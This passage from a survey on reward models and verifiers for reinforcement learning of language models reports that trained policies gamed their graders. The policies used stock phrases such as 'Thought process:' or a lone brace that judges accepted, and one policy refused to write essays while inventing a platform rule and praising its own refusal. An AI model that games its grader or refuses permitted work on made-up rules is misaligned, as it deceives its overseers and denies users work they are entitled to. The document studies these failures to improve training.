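The direction of change agrees with the theory, but at a $J$ of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, which $J$ alone doesn't predict. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up. With a KL penalty, the theory predicts that they wouldn't, because the penalty holds the policy at a balance point that depends on $J$.

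A positive $J$ doesn't guarantee success. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers flipped the rewards for 30% of the questions, even though $J$ was still 0.4. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when they flipped 40%, compared with 75.9% without flips.

$J$ could realistically be negative on hard problems. The hypothetical verifier that accepts 51% of a strong generator's right answers and 83% of its wrong ones has a $J$ of −0.32, so training against it would make the policy worse.

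### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Real verifiers' errors often follow a pattern, and the policy can learn it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added patterned errors to an otherwise exact checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B, which at first got about 21% of the sums right.

Accuracy after training was 85.6% with the exact checker and 82.2% when the checker also accepted half of all wrong answers at random. When the checker instead accepted any output containing the word "python", accuracy was 0.6%.

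The policy wrote Python code, which it couldn't run, and made up the output, rather than simply adding the word to its usual solutions. With "Certainly" as the trigger, it mostly put the word in front of a sensible solution and reached 64.3%. By then the checker accepted nearly everything, so the policy had little left to learn from.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to a trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would have received from a perfect verifier. They tested 51 three-word phrases as triggers, one per training run. Common phrases that tended to appear in bad outputs caused a collapse. For instance, rewarding "reason step by" taught a model to repeat its instructions instead of answering. Common phrases that tended to appear in good outputs held accuracy at a middling level, and rare phrases from bad outputs mostly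 disappeared before they did any harm.

The effect of a verifier error therefore also depends on the starting policy. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" in training, so the same planted error had no effect on it.

The error rate at the start of training may not predict how much a checker's errors harm the model. In one comparison, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, either on both sides or on only one. The one-sided version accepted fewer wrong answers at first but led to worse results, probably because it taught the model to aim consistently too high or too low. A single measurement of $J$ has the same weakness. As the trigger spreads, the false positive rate rises towards 100%, and a $J$ that began near 1 falls to about zero.

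False negatives that follow a pattern are less harmful because the policy can learn to avoid them. When a checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector. Accuracy still improved, though late.

### Stock phrases that fool judges

Similar triggers also arise without being planted. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a policy with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, comparing each response with a reference answer. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted only of openings such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", but the judge kept marking them correct. Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of the policy's outputs ended up as "Thought process:".

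Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such responses on a range of judges. On questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time, GPT-4o 29%, OpenAI's o1 3.4% and Claude 4 0.5%. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B accepted it only 12% of the time, so a larger judge isn't necessarily safer. Asking judges to reason first or taking a majority vote didn't reliably help, but leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped a lot.

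Some newer judges have the same weakness. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found that Qwen3.6-35B accepted a single opening brace as the correct answer to 85% of 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B, tested the same way, accepted each of the paper's test strings on at most 1.5% of the problems.

A judge's weakness harms training only if the policy produces outputs that trigger it. Lyu and colleagues therefore measured a pattern's *exposure*, which is the share of the policy's outputs that show the pattern multiplied by the share of those that the judge accepts. If 4% of outputs show a pattern and the judge accepts 60% of them, a training step with 256 outputs rewards the pattern about six times. A pattern that appears in only 0.3% of outputs earns a reward less than once per step on average, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

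In the main experiment, a policy exploited its judge in 12 of 36 runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but was the one the judge accepted most readily in only six. Exposure did not always predict what happened later, because a pattern the judge accepts more readily can replace the first one.

The policy was a small model that almost never produced these strings by itself (19 times in about 175,000 responses). The researchers had to add the strings to its fine-tuning data, and without them it exploited nothing within 300 steps. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which known weakness a policy will exploit than about how often policies discover weaknesses on their own.

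### One right answer in a thousand

Suppose again that a policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, but the verifier now accepts 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. The verifier's $J$ is 0.89, close to the maximum of 1. Yet out of 100,000 attempts it accepts 90 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so only about 8% of the accepted answers are correct.

Training can still improve the policy if the verifier's errors are random. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group average, and the verifier accepts about 1.09% of all answers. It accepts right answers far more often than that, so in a large group their expected advantage is about +8.6. It accepts any particular kind of wrong answer 1% of the time, slightly below the average, so the expected advantage is about −0.009. Training reinforces the wrong answers that are accepted, but it penalises similar answers the other 99% of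 the time, and the penalties slightly outweigh the reinforcement. The share of accepted answers that are right also rises as the policy improves, reaching 48% when the policy succeeds 1% of the time and 91% when it succeeds 10% of the time.

Progress is slow at first much more because the policy rarely succeeds than because the verifier makes random errors. By Rad's equation, the policy initially improves about 3.7 times more slowly with this verifier than with a perfect one. But even with a perfect verifier, its success rate initially rises about 4,000 times more slowly than it would if the policy were already right half the time.

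The result changes if the policy can exploit the errors. Suppose the 1% of wrong answers that the verifier accepts all contain one stock phrase, and that the verifier accepts every answer containing it. The error rates measured on a benchmark would be the same, as would the $J$ of 0.89. But the phrase now has an expected advantage of about +9.5, higher than that of a right answer, and the policy already uses it ten times as often as it gives a right answer. Training will therefore make the phrase more common first. When nearly every output contains it, the verifier accepts nearly everything, and a right answer without the phrase has a negative advantage because the verifier accepts it only 90% of the time.

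Experiments by Lyu and colleagues support the same conclusion. Policies exploited their judges on problems that the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, but never on problems it had solved five to seven times. An accepted exploit had fewer other accepted answers to be compared with on the hard problems, so it received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have received on the easy ones. The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, which may explain some of the difference in exploitation.

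Real errors often fall between the two extremes. A deterministic verifier accepts the same wrong proof every time, so its errors are never strictly random. They act like random errors only if the wrong outputs it accepts share no pattern the policy can learn. Gupta and Joshi describe an intermediate case, in which researchers replaced correct reference answers with the model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them, but did not collapse.

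For problems beyond human ability, a verifier could therefore be wrong about most of what it accepts and still be useful, provided its errors don't share a feature that the policy can learn. This condition is hard to confirm when nobody can identify the errors.

### What each remedy was tested on

There is little evidence on remedies. Of the 58 studies in Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey, only seven tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models. Gupta and Joshi found no remedy shown to work against both random and exploitable errors. Most of the evidence also comes from one family of models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

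Developers who know a verifier's error rates can adjust training to compensate for its errors. In one experiment with planted false negatives, such a correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. But the same correction failed when the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, and nobody has tested it against exploitable errors.

**Ensembles.** A developer can train several reward models and trust a high score only when they agree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five on the same data, varying the random starting point and the order of examples. One method used the lowest of the five scores as the reward. Another used the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If three models score an output 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the average is 0.63 but the lowest score is 0.2, so with the first method an output that two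 of the three overrate still gets a low reward.

Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold model, and in some runs they flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n, both cautious methods eliminated over-optimisation. With reinforcement learning, the methods reduced it but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it.

Ensembles work less well when their members make the same mistakes. The five reward models in this experiment were trained on the same data, so an error learned from it would probably appear in all of them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier-model judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Methods for combining such correlated judges have not yet been tested in reinforcement learning.

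**KL limits.** Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. At any given KL divergence, the true reward was about the same with the penalty as without it. Coste and colleagues eliminated over-optimisation with a KL penalty alone, but the penalty had to be 20 times as strong as the one they used with an ensemble, and it noticeably reduced the final true reward.

Stopping early also requires knowing where the true reward peaks, which a developer can't measure on outputs that nobody can judge. A limit on KL divergence may block a discovery before it blocks an exploit. Raising the stock phrase from 1% of outputs to all of them takes a KL divergence of about 4.6, the same as the earlier switch to constant hedging. Going from one right answer in a thousand to always being right requires about 6.9, so any limit loose enough to allow reliable success also allows the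 exploit.

**Hardened judges.** Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence from each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled these fragments as incorrect, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples to train new judges. The new judges rejected the ten stock responses almost every time, although the added examples contained none of those phrases. In the worst visible case, the larger judge accepted a lone comma on 5.1% of one set of open-domain questions. The smaller judge agreed with human verdicts about as well as the best existing judges. But Zhao and colleagues tested only fixed responses and didn't train a policy against the new judges.

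Gupta and Joshi report a more demanding test, in which researchers searched for strings that fooled a judge, trained the judge to reject them, and then used it in reinforcement learning. This prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A fresh search still found strings that the retrained judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern a policy exploited, the policy exploited a different one 10 to 20 steps later.

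A developer can also keep the judge unchanged and penalise outputs that look like exploits. In another study from the survey, researchers found a direction in a model's internal activity that accompanied its attempts at shortcuts, and reduced the advantage of outputs that scored high on it. Cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% of outputs, and the share of programming problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

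**Occasional trusted checks.** Egashira and colleagues periodically replaced the faulty checker with the exact one. Using the exact checker at every tenth step rescued the runs that had stalled at a middling accuracy, but it only slowed the collapse caused by the word "python". Preventing that collapse required an exact check at every second step, and even then the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

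They also tried making the planted error intermittent. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it, presumably because right answers still received twice the reward on average. When the checker accepted them 80% of the time, training was much slower, but accuracy no longer collapsed completely. Training may therefore stop favouring an exploit well before the verifier catches every instance of it.

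Choosing carefully what to check may reduce the number of trusted verdicts needed. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that rewarded a policy for matching its own majority answer. Providing correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers selected those problems deliberately, but not when they picked them at random.

In a run the size of R1-Zero's, an exact check at every tenth step would still require more than 500,000 trusted verdicts, and one at every second step about 2.7 million. A program can supply that many verdicts for sums. An expert might need hours to judge each research plan or long informal proof, if any expert could judge it at all.

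## Judging new subjects and open-ended answers

Few subjects outside mathematics and programming have a program that can reliably check hundreds of thousands of answers. For medicine, law or creative writing, developers usually use a learned verifier, or the policy itself, to grade answers. The main methods differ in what someone must provide for each training question.

| Method | What each question needs | What produces the score |
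|---|---|---|
| Reference comparison | A known answer | A judge that decides whether two answers match |
| Probability reward | A known answer | The policy's own probability of giving that answer |
| Rubric | A list of criteria | A judge that checks each criterion |
| Judge without a reference | Nothing beyond the question | A model that has learned from earlier judgments |

Methods that need a known answer can bring many more subjects into training, but they can't by themselves judge what nobody knows.

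### Comparing answers with a reference

Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their exam data had a single numerical answer that rules could check. The share across many subjects was 45.4%. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, note that rules can also reject a correct short answer for using an equivalent unit, such as "4.9 N·m" instead of "4.9 J".

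Su and colleagues wanted to train a judge that could recognise equivalent answers. They took 638,000 multiple-choice college exam questions in at least 48 subjects and removed the wrong options, so that the policy had to write an answer. They trained a policy on a sample of these questions and some school mathematics, using Qwen2.5-72B to compare the last line of each response with the reference answer. They then used the resulting 160,000 judgements to train a model a tenth the size of Qwen2.5-72B to make the same comparison.

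They compared this small judge with a rule that accepted any response containing the reference text. The table shows the trained policies' accuracy on the exam questions.

| Training questions | Rule-based reward | Learned judge |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 26.2% | 30.8% |
| 60,000 | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| 100,000 | 16.9% | 35.0% |

More training made the policy worse when the rule supplied the reward and better when the judge did. The rule resembles the program that accepted any text containing "408", so the policy may have learned to exploit the rule. Su and colleagues also trained on two other sets of questions that the judge had not been trained on. Training with the judge gave scores of 39.8% and 44.0%, compared with 29.4% and 33.9% with the rule.

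These scores may overstate the judge's accuracy, because Qwen2.5-72B both supplied the judge's training verdicts and marked the final tests. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with GPT-4o, but Zhao and colleagues found that both models sometimes accept stock phrases as correct answers.

Ma and colleagues trained an even smaller verifier, with 1.5 billion parameters, which writes out its reasoning before deciding whether an answer matches. They collected questions from the web that came with human-written answers and had Gemini 2.0 Flash attempt each one eight times. They dropped the questions it got right every time or never, and other filters reduced the set to about 230,000. After training on these questions, a small Qwen3 model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic and professional subjects, rose from 51.6% to 62.8%.

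Dropping the questions that Gemini never solved removes many faulty ones. It also removes any sound question that was too hard for Gemini, so a collection built this way contains few problems near the frontier.

### Using the policy's own probability

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, do without a judge. The policy writes its reasoning and an answer, and a program replaces that answer with the reference. The program then looks up the probability $p_i$ that the policy gives to each of the reference's $n$ tokens after this reasoning, and the probability $p_i^0$ that it gives to the same token without any reasoning. The reward is

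$$\max\Big(0,\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^0\Big)$$

The reward is 0.7 if reasoning raises the average token probability from 0.2 to 0.9, and zero if reasoning lowers the average. Multiplying the token probabilities would give the probability of the whole answer, but a single unexpected synonym could dominate the reward. For example, if an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the 0.01 to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but raises the average only from 0.54 to 0.55.

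Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 of Ma's non-mathematical questions, and it averaged 53.6% on seven tests. Ma's policy of the same size, trained with a learned verifier, averaged 52.0%, and one trained with rule-based rewards averaged 52.6%, so the learned verifier had no advantage over rules in this comparison. Rules did much worse on Su's data, possibly because the reference answers were often long and loosely structured.

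*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) uses a similar method, which rewards the model according to the probability it assigns to the complete reference answer. According to the paper, this matches or beats training with a verifier, but the method averaged only 49.4% when Yu and colleagues reproduced it on a different model. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang et al. (2025) apply a related idea to written proofs, which can't be graded by answer matching. They report better results than they got from training only on problems a program can check.

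Such training still needs a known proof for each one the policy attempts. The reward also measures how well the policy's reasoning predicts the text of the known proof, so reasoning that leads to a different valid proof would probably earn less.

### When a checklist beats a single verdict

A judge can use a rubric even when a question has no single right answer. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studied the simplest kind, a checklist of $K$ requirements where the reward is the fraction the judge considers met. Averaging many verdicts reduces random error, but it also gives partial credit to answers that fail overall.

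Let $a'$ be the chance that the judge credits a requirement the answer meets, $b'$ the chance that it credits one the answer doesn't meet, and $c$ the share of requirements met. Let $b$ be the chance that a single overall verdict would accept the failing answer. If the judge's errors on different requirements are independent, the checklist gives at least as accurate a training signal for that answer whenever

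$$\big(b' + (a' - b')\,c\big)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le b$$

Suppose there are ten requirements and the judge is right about each 90% of the time. For an answer that meets only one, the checklist is the better choice if a single verdict would accept the answer more than about 6% of the time. For an answer that meets nine, that threshold rises to about 70%. A checklist therefore reliably gives poor answers low scores, but it scores near misses too highly, such as a ten-step proof with one false step.

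Dash and colleagues tested their method on instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. Training on a learned judge's checklist scores raised accuracy by up to 11.1 percentage points. But when the policy also served as the judge, without safeguards, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. The policy could raise its reward by becoming a more lenient judge instead of writing better answers.

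### Judges that misapply the rubric

A rubric reward can fail because of the judge or because of the rubric. Suppose a patient asks about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner, and one criterion requires the answer to warn of bleeding and advise calling a doctor. If the judge credits an answer that only warns of bleeding, the judge is wrong. If the answer does both but also invents a safe dose, and no criterion covers doses, a judge that applies the rubric perfectly will still reward a dangerous answer.

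In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria the judge had newly credited since the last check and counted a credit as wrong if three newer frontier models all rejected it.

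| Training judge | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge disagreed with the majority of the panel on 17% of medical criteria, and wrong credits made up 10.3% of its verdicts. These figures cover all criteria, while the table covers only new credits, so they aren't directly comparable. But a developer who saw only the 17% would have had little reason to expect that most of the new credits the policy earned late in training would be wrong.

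The judges' errors fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, as in the warfarin example. In 35%, it credited something the answer had only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or merely the right topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in much the same way.

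Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to produce those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric unaided. In every run, it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. A developer could use this to decide when to stop training, but not to tell whether the rubric itself is a poor guide.

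### Rubrics that leave something out

On the medical questions, training with even the strong judge produced a policy that wrote worse answers when graded without the rubric. The three frontier models rated the trained policy's answers better than the original's on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but rated the original's better on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

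The likely cause is how the rubrics were weighted. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. It's much easier to list the facts a good answer should mention than all the ways it could go wrong. Under this weighting, the policy could raise its score by writing more, and its longer answers contained more false claims.

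The strong judge still helped, roughly halving the overall loss in quality compared with the weak judge. However, a developer might easily have missed the remaining loss, because the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians. HealthBench also gives most of its weight to what an answer contains, so it probably fails to detect the same loss.

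Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy only once, and their judges without a rubric were also language models. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same pattern in every repeated run. The policy's coverage score rose by five points while its appropriateness score fell by 28, and its answers became four times as long. The same judge gave both scores, so the difference came from the criteria. Judges without a rubric again preferred the untrained model, though in dialogue and writing they preferred the trained one, perhaps because extra coverage does less harm in a story than in medical advice.

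*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) also reports gains under this kind of check. It trained with a rubric distilled from experts and rewards for finding relevant documents. Two judges who never saw the rubric confirmed the improvement, but they did see the correct answer, which made their job easier than that of Mahmoud's judges.

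Judges also have biases that no rubric mentions, such as a preference for long or confident answers. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests regularly scoring the policy with a second, stronger judge. If the first judge always scores a little too high, the gap between their scores stays constant, so a widening gap is a sign of exploitation.

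Rubrics often depend on a known answer, even when they seem not to. The rubrics in Mahmoud's experiment came from a collection that software had generated from reference responses. For a question nobody can answer, people could still require a research plan to state its assumptions or include a control group, but they couldn't list the facts that a correct answer should contain, which account for most of the weight in these rubrics.

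### Two reward models with the same training

A reward model without a reference answer or a rubric must score an answer from what it has learned. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of reward model built from the same language models and trained on the same preferences. They showed that a small difference in design can change how a reward model generalises.

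An *explicit* reward model adds a small layer that turns the language model's internal representation of the question and answer into a score. An *implicit* reward model has no such layer. Its score for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ depends on how much training has changed the answer's probability:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the probability before training, $\pi$ gives it afterwards, and $\beta$ is a constant.

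Razin and colleagues trained six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on general preferences. The explicit models usually ranked paraphrased or translated test answers more accurately than the implicit models did. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both, the implicit models did as well or better. A developer who tested only on new wording would therefore choose an explicit model, which might be worse on a new subject.

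They attribute the difference in wording to the implicit model learning about particular words. Raising the probability of "three hours" doesn't necessarily raise the probability of "180 minutes", and can even lower it. An explicit model scores the internal representation, which may be similar for both phrases.

Although an implicit reward model is also a generator, Razin and colleagues proved that it doesn't have to learn to produce right answers before it can recognise them. This rules out another explanation that had seemed plausible. Suppose training doubles the probability of every right answer, from one in a trillion to two in a trillion, and leaves the probabilities of wrong answers almost unchanged. Right answers then score about $0.69\beta$ and wrong ones about zero, so the model ranks them perfectly but still almost never produces a right one. In general, right answers can score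 at least $\delta$ more than wrong ones without their total probability growing by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

The proof shows that such a verifier can exist, but not that training will find it. An experiment by Razin and colleagues suggests that training sometimes does. They trained a model with a billion parameters on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. When used as an implicit reward model, it picked the valid route from a pair 99.3% of the time on new networks, even though it generated no valid routes itself.

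This is encouraging for anyone who needs a verifier for problems that no model can solve. But the training labels here were certain to be right, because a simple program can check a route.

Preserving what the language model already knows can also help a reward model generalise. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) kept training a small reward model to write good responses while it learned to score them (*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*). Its accuracy rose from 72.1% to 73.2% on familiar data and from 73.4% to 79.8% on an unfamiliar test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

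### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge can also write out its reasoning before giving a score. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) describes an early version that reasoned about a solution and then answered whether it was correct, with the probability of "yes" as the score. Using it to choose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions to school word problems raised the share solved from 73% to 93.4%. DeepSeek's generalist reward model (2025) also writes its own principles for judging each question before it criticises and scores the answers.

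*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges also train better policies. The open model gpt-oss-120b served as a stronger judge, in the role of Gao's gold model, and scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict these scores, either directly or after reasoning. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the stronger judge's written reasoning.

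With the direct judges, the stronger judge's scores eventually fell, the usual sign of over-optimisation, and a larger judge only delayed this.

With the reasoning judges, the stronger judge's scores kept rising, slowly at first and then quickly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. When the researchers read the answers, they found that a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B was getting high scores by refusing requests. When asked for an essay on personal habits, it said that the platform's policy forbade writing essays. It then wrote a marker suggesting that its response had ended, praised its own refusal, and made up a policy to justify it. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers, and all of them used this strategy.

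The stronger judge still accepted these answers after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. In a separate creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1, the judge preferred the answers of the policy, a small Llama model, to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time, which placed the policy above Gemini 2.5.

The reasoning judges had probably copied the stronger judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, since judges that learned to reason without imitating it produced policies that the stronger judge marked down. If so, a verifier that closely imitates how people reason about an answer might likewise lead a policy to give answers that fool people.

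The result also casts doubt on using a gold model to detect over-optimisation, because here the stronger judge's score never fell. People found the problem by reading the answers, which was easy because anyone can tell a refusal from an essay. They might not notice an equally empty research plan in a field they can't judge.

### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Benchmarks such as RewardBench mostly measure how often a reward model picks the better of two responses from a fixed set. Mahmoud's judge that agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria produced clearly better policies than the one that agreed on 76% to 83%. This fits the earlier evidence that large differences in accuracy matter for training.

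Smaller differences in judges' accuracy can be misleading. Gupta and Joshi cite a checklist-based judge that is less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models but trains better policies. A difference of a few points between Liu's judges may also mean little. The table gives each judge's agreement with the stronger judge on a fixed set of answers (100 would be perfect) and the stronger judge's assessment of the policies each one trained.

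| Training judge | Agreement | Stronger judge's final scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, direct, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8 billion, reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 14 billion, direct | 87.8 | Low |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasoning | 85.9 | High |

The judge with the highest agreement had worse results than the one with the lowest, the opposite of what a benchmark would suggest. High scores don't mean good answers either, since the policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge scored highly but refused to write essays.

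Results on the fixed set could hardly have predicted this, because the set's answers came from ordinary language models, which had no incentive to make up a policy against essays.

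## Retraining the verifier as the generator improves

Developers can retrain the verifier during a training run. The policy changes only a little at each step, so a verifier that is updated often only has to judge outputs fairly similar to its latest training data. After many updates, it might still be accurate on outputs that the original version would have misjudged.

But each update needs labels, and mistakes in them can build up unless something keeps correcting them. Suppose each verifier labels the training data for the next one, and every round turns 2% of the remaining correct judgments into mistakes that no later round fixes. After ten rounds, about 82% of the judgments are still correct, and after fifty, only about 36% are.

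### Updating a reward model with old labels

The cheapest way to update the verifier is to reuse labels the developer already has. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why a fixed reward model can go wrong even with unlimited data. People compare answers that the starting policy wrote, and the reward model learns the best fit to those comparisons. If the model can't reproduce human preferences exactly, the best fit for those answers usually differs from the best fit for the answers the policy writes later.

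Their method periodically refits the reward model to the same comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy would write. For a comparison between answers $a$ and $b$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(b)}$$

where each $\pi$ is the probability that the current or starting policy gives to the answer. If the policy has become three times as likely to write $a$ and twice as likely to write $b$, the comparison counts six times as much.

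With a large reward model judging in place of humans, a small policy's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training and 73.6% with the new method. The weights may not explain most of this gain. The method also measures KL divergence from a recent policy instead of the original one, and in a separate single-run comparison that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. Ackermann and colleagues also raised the weights to the power 0.001 to stop a few comparisons from dominating, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.014.

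Reweighting can't add information that the old comparisons lack. If the starting policy never used a certain trick, no choice of weights will reveal that people dislike it.

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update the reward model at every training step, also without new labels. The reward model takes the policy's internal activity as input along with its answers. Each update trains the reward model to prefer the answer it scored highest for a question over the one it scored lowest. This method raised win rates on a dialogue benchmark by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. But if the highest-scoring answer is an exploit, the update strengthens the reward model's preference for it.

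### DeepSeekMath-V2

The best-documented attempt to train a verifier and a generator alternately is DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). It deals with mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which neither an answer matcher nor a proof kernel can check. The verifier receives a problem and a proof, but no reference solution.

They collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests and had a language model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to describe any flaws and predict the score. If the expert's score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the verifier's reward is

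$$1 - |s' - s|$$

provided that it uses the required format. Giving 0.5 to a proof that the expert scored 0 therefore earns half the reward.

A verifier can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while describing a flaw that doesn't exist. The mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's analyses on whether the flaws described were real and justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, on these scores, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score for the analysis.

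The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, but its predictions of the experts' scores were no more accurate. The meta-verifier that scored the analyses was also used to train the verifier, so the quality scores partly measure how well the verifier had learned to get high scores from it. Expert ratings of the new analyses would have been stronger evidence.

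The generator learned to write a proof followed by an evaluation of that proof. Its reward, again for outputs in the right format, was

$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,q$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own score, and $q$ is the meta-verifier's score for the self-evaluation. A generator that writes a worthless proof and rates it perfect gets no reward. If it instead correctly explains what is wrong with the proof, it can get 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate self-evaluation gets the full reward of 1.

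This encourages the generator to report flaws that the verifier can detect, but a faulty proof that the verifier accepts still earns the full reward if the generator also rates it correct.

### Labels for the next verifier

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. DeepSeek's team therefore automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of a proof.
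2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the model makes $m$ further checks of whether the flaw is real. A majority has to confirm it.
3. If at least $k$ of the analyses giving the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis reports a flaw that the checks confirm, the proof gets the label 1. The team discards any remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

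The next verifier can then learn to find in one attempt a flaw that the current one finds in only some of many attempts. The example below uses 64 analyses and a threshold of two, chosen only for illustration, and assumes that the analyses err independently and that all reports of a flaw give the same score. The table shows the rounded results for three kinds of proof.

| Proof | Chance that an analysis reports a flaw and the checks confirm it | Labelled flawed | Set aside | Labelled correct |
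|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a flaw the verifier sometimes finds | 5% | 84% | 13% | 4% |
| Has a flaw the verifier almost never finds | 0.1% | 0.2% | 6% | 94% |
| Is correct but causes occasional false alarms | 1% | 13% | 34% | 53% |

Running the verifier repeatedly works well for a flaw that it finds once in twenty attempts, but does little for one that it finds once in a thousand. When every attempt misses the flaw, the proof is labelled correct, and the next verifier learns from that label to accept similar proofs. Training also makes the generator more likely to write such proofs, because they earn a full reward.

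DeepSeek's training method may make shared blind spots more likely. The generator started each round as a copy of the verifier, and from the second round on, the verifier started from a model that could both generate and verify. The trained verifier could also do the meta-verifier's job, so the same model could write a criticism and confirm it.

In the last two rounds, the automatic rule replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they don't give the rate of agreement.

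### Who graded the proofs

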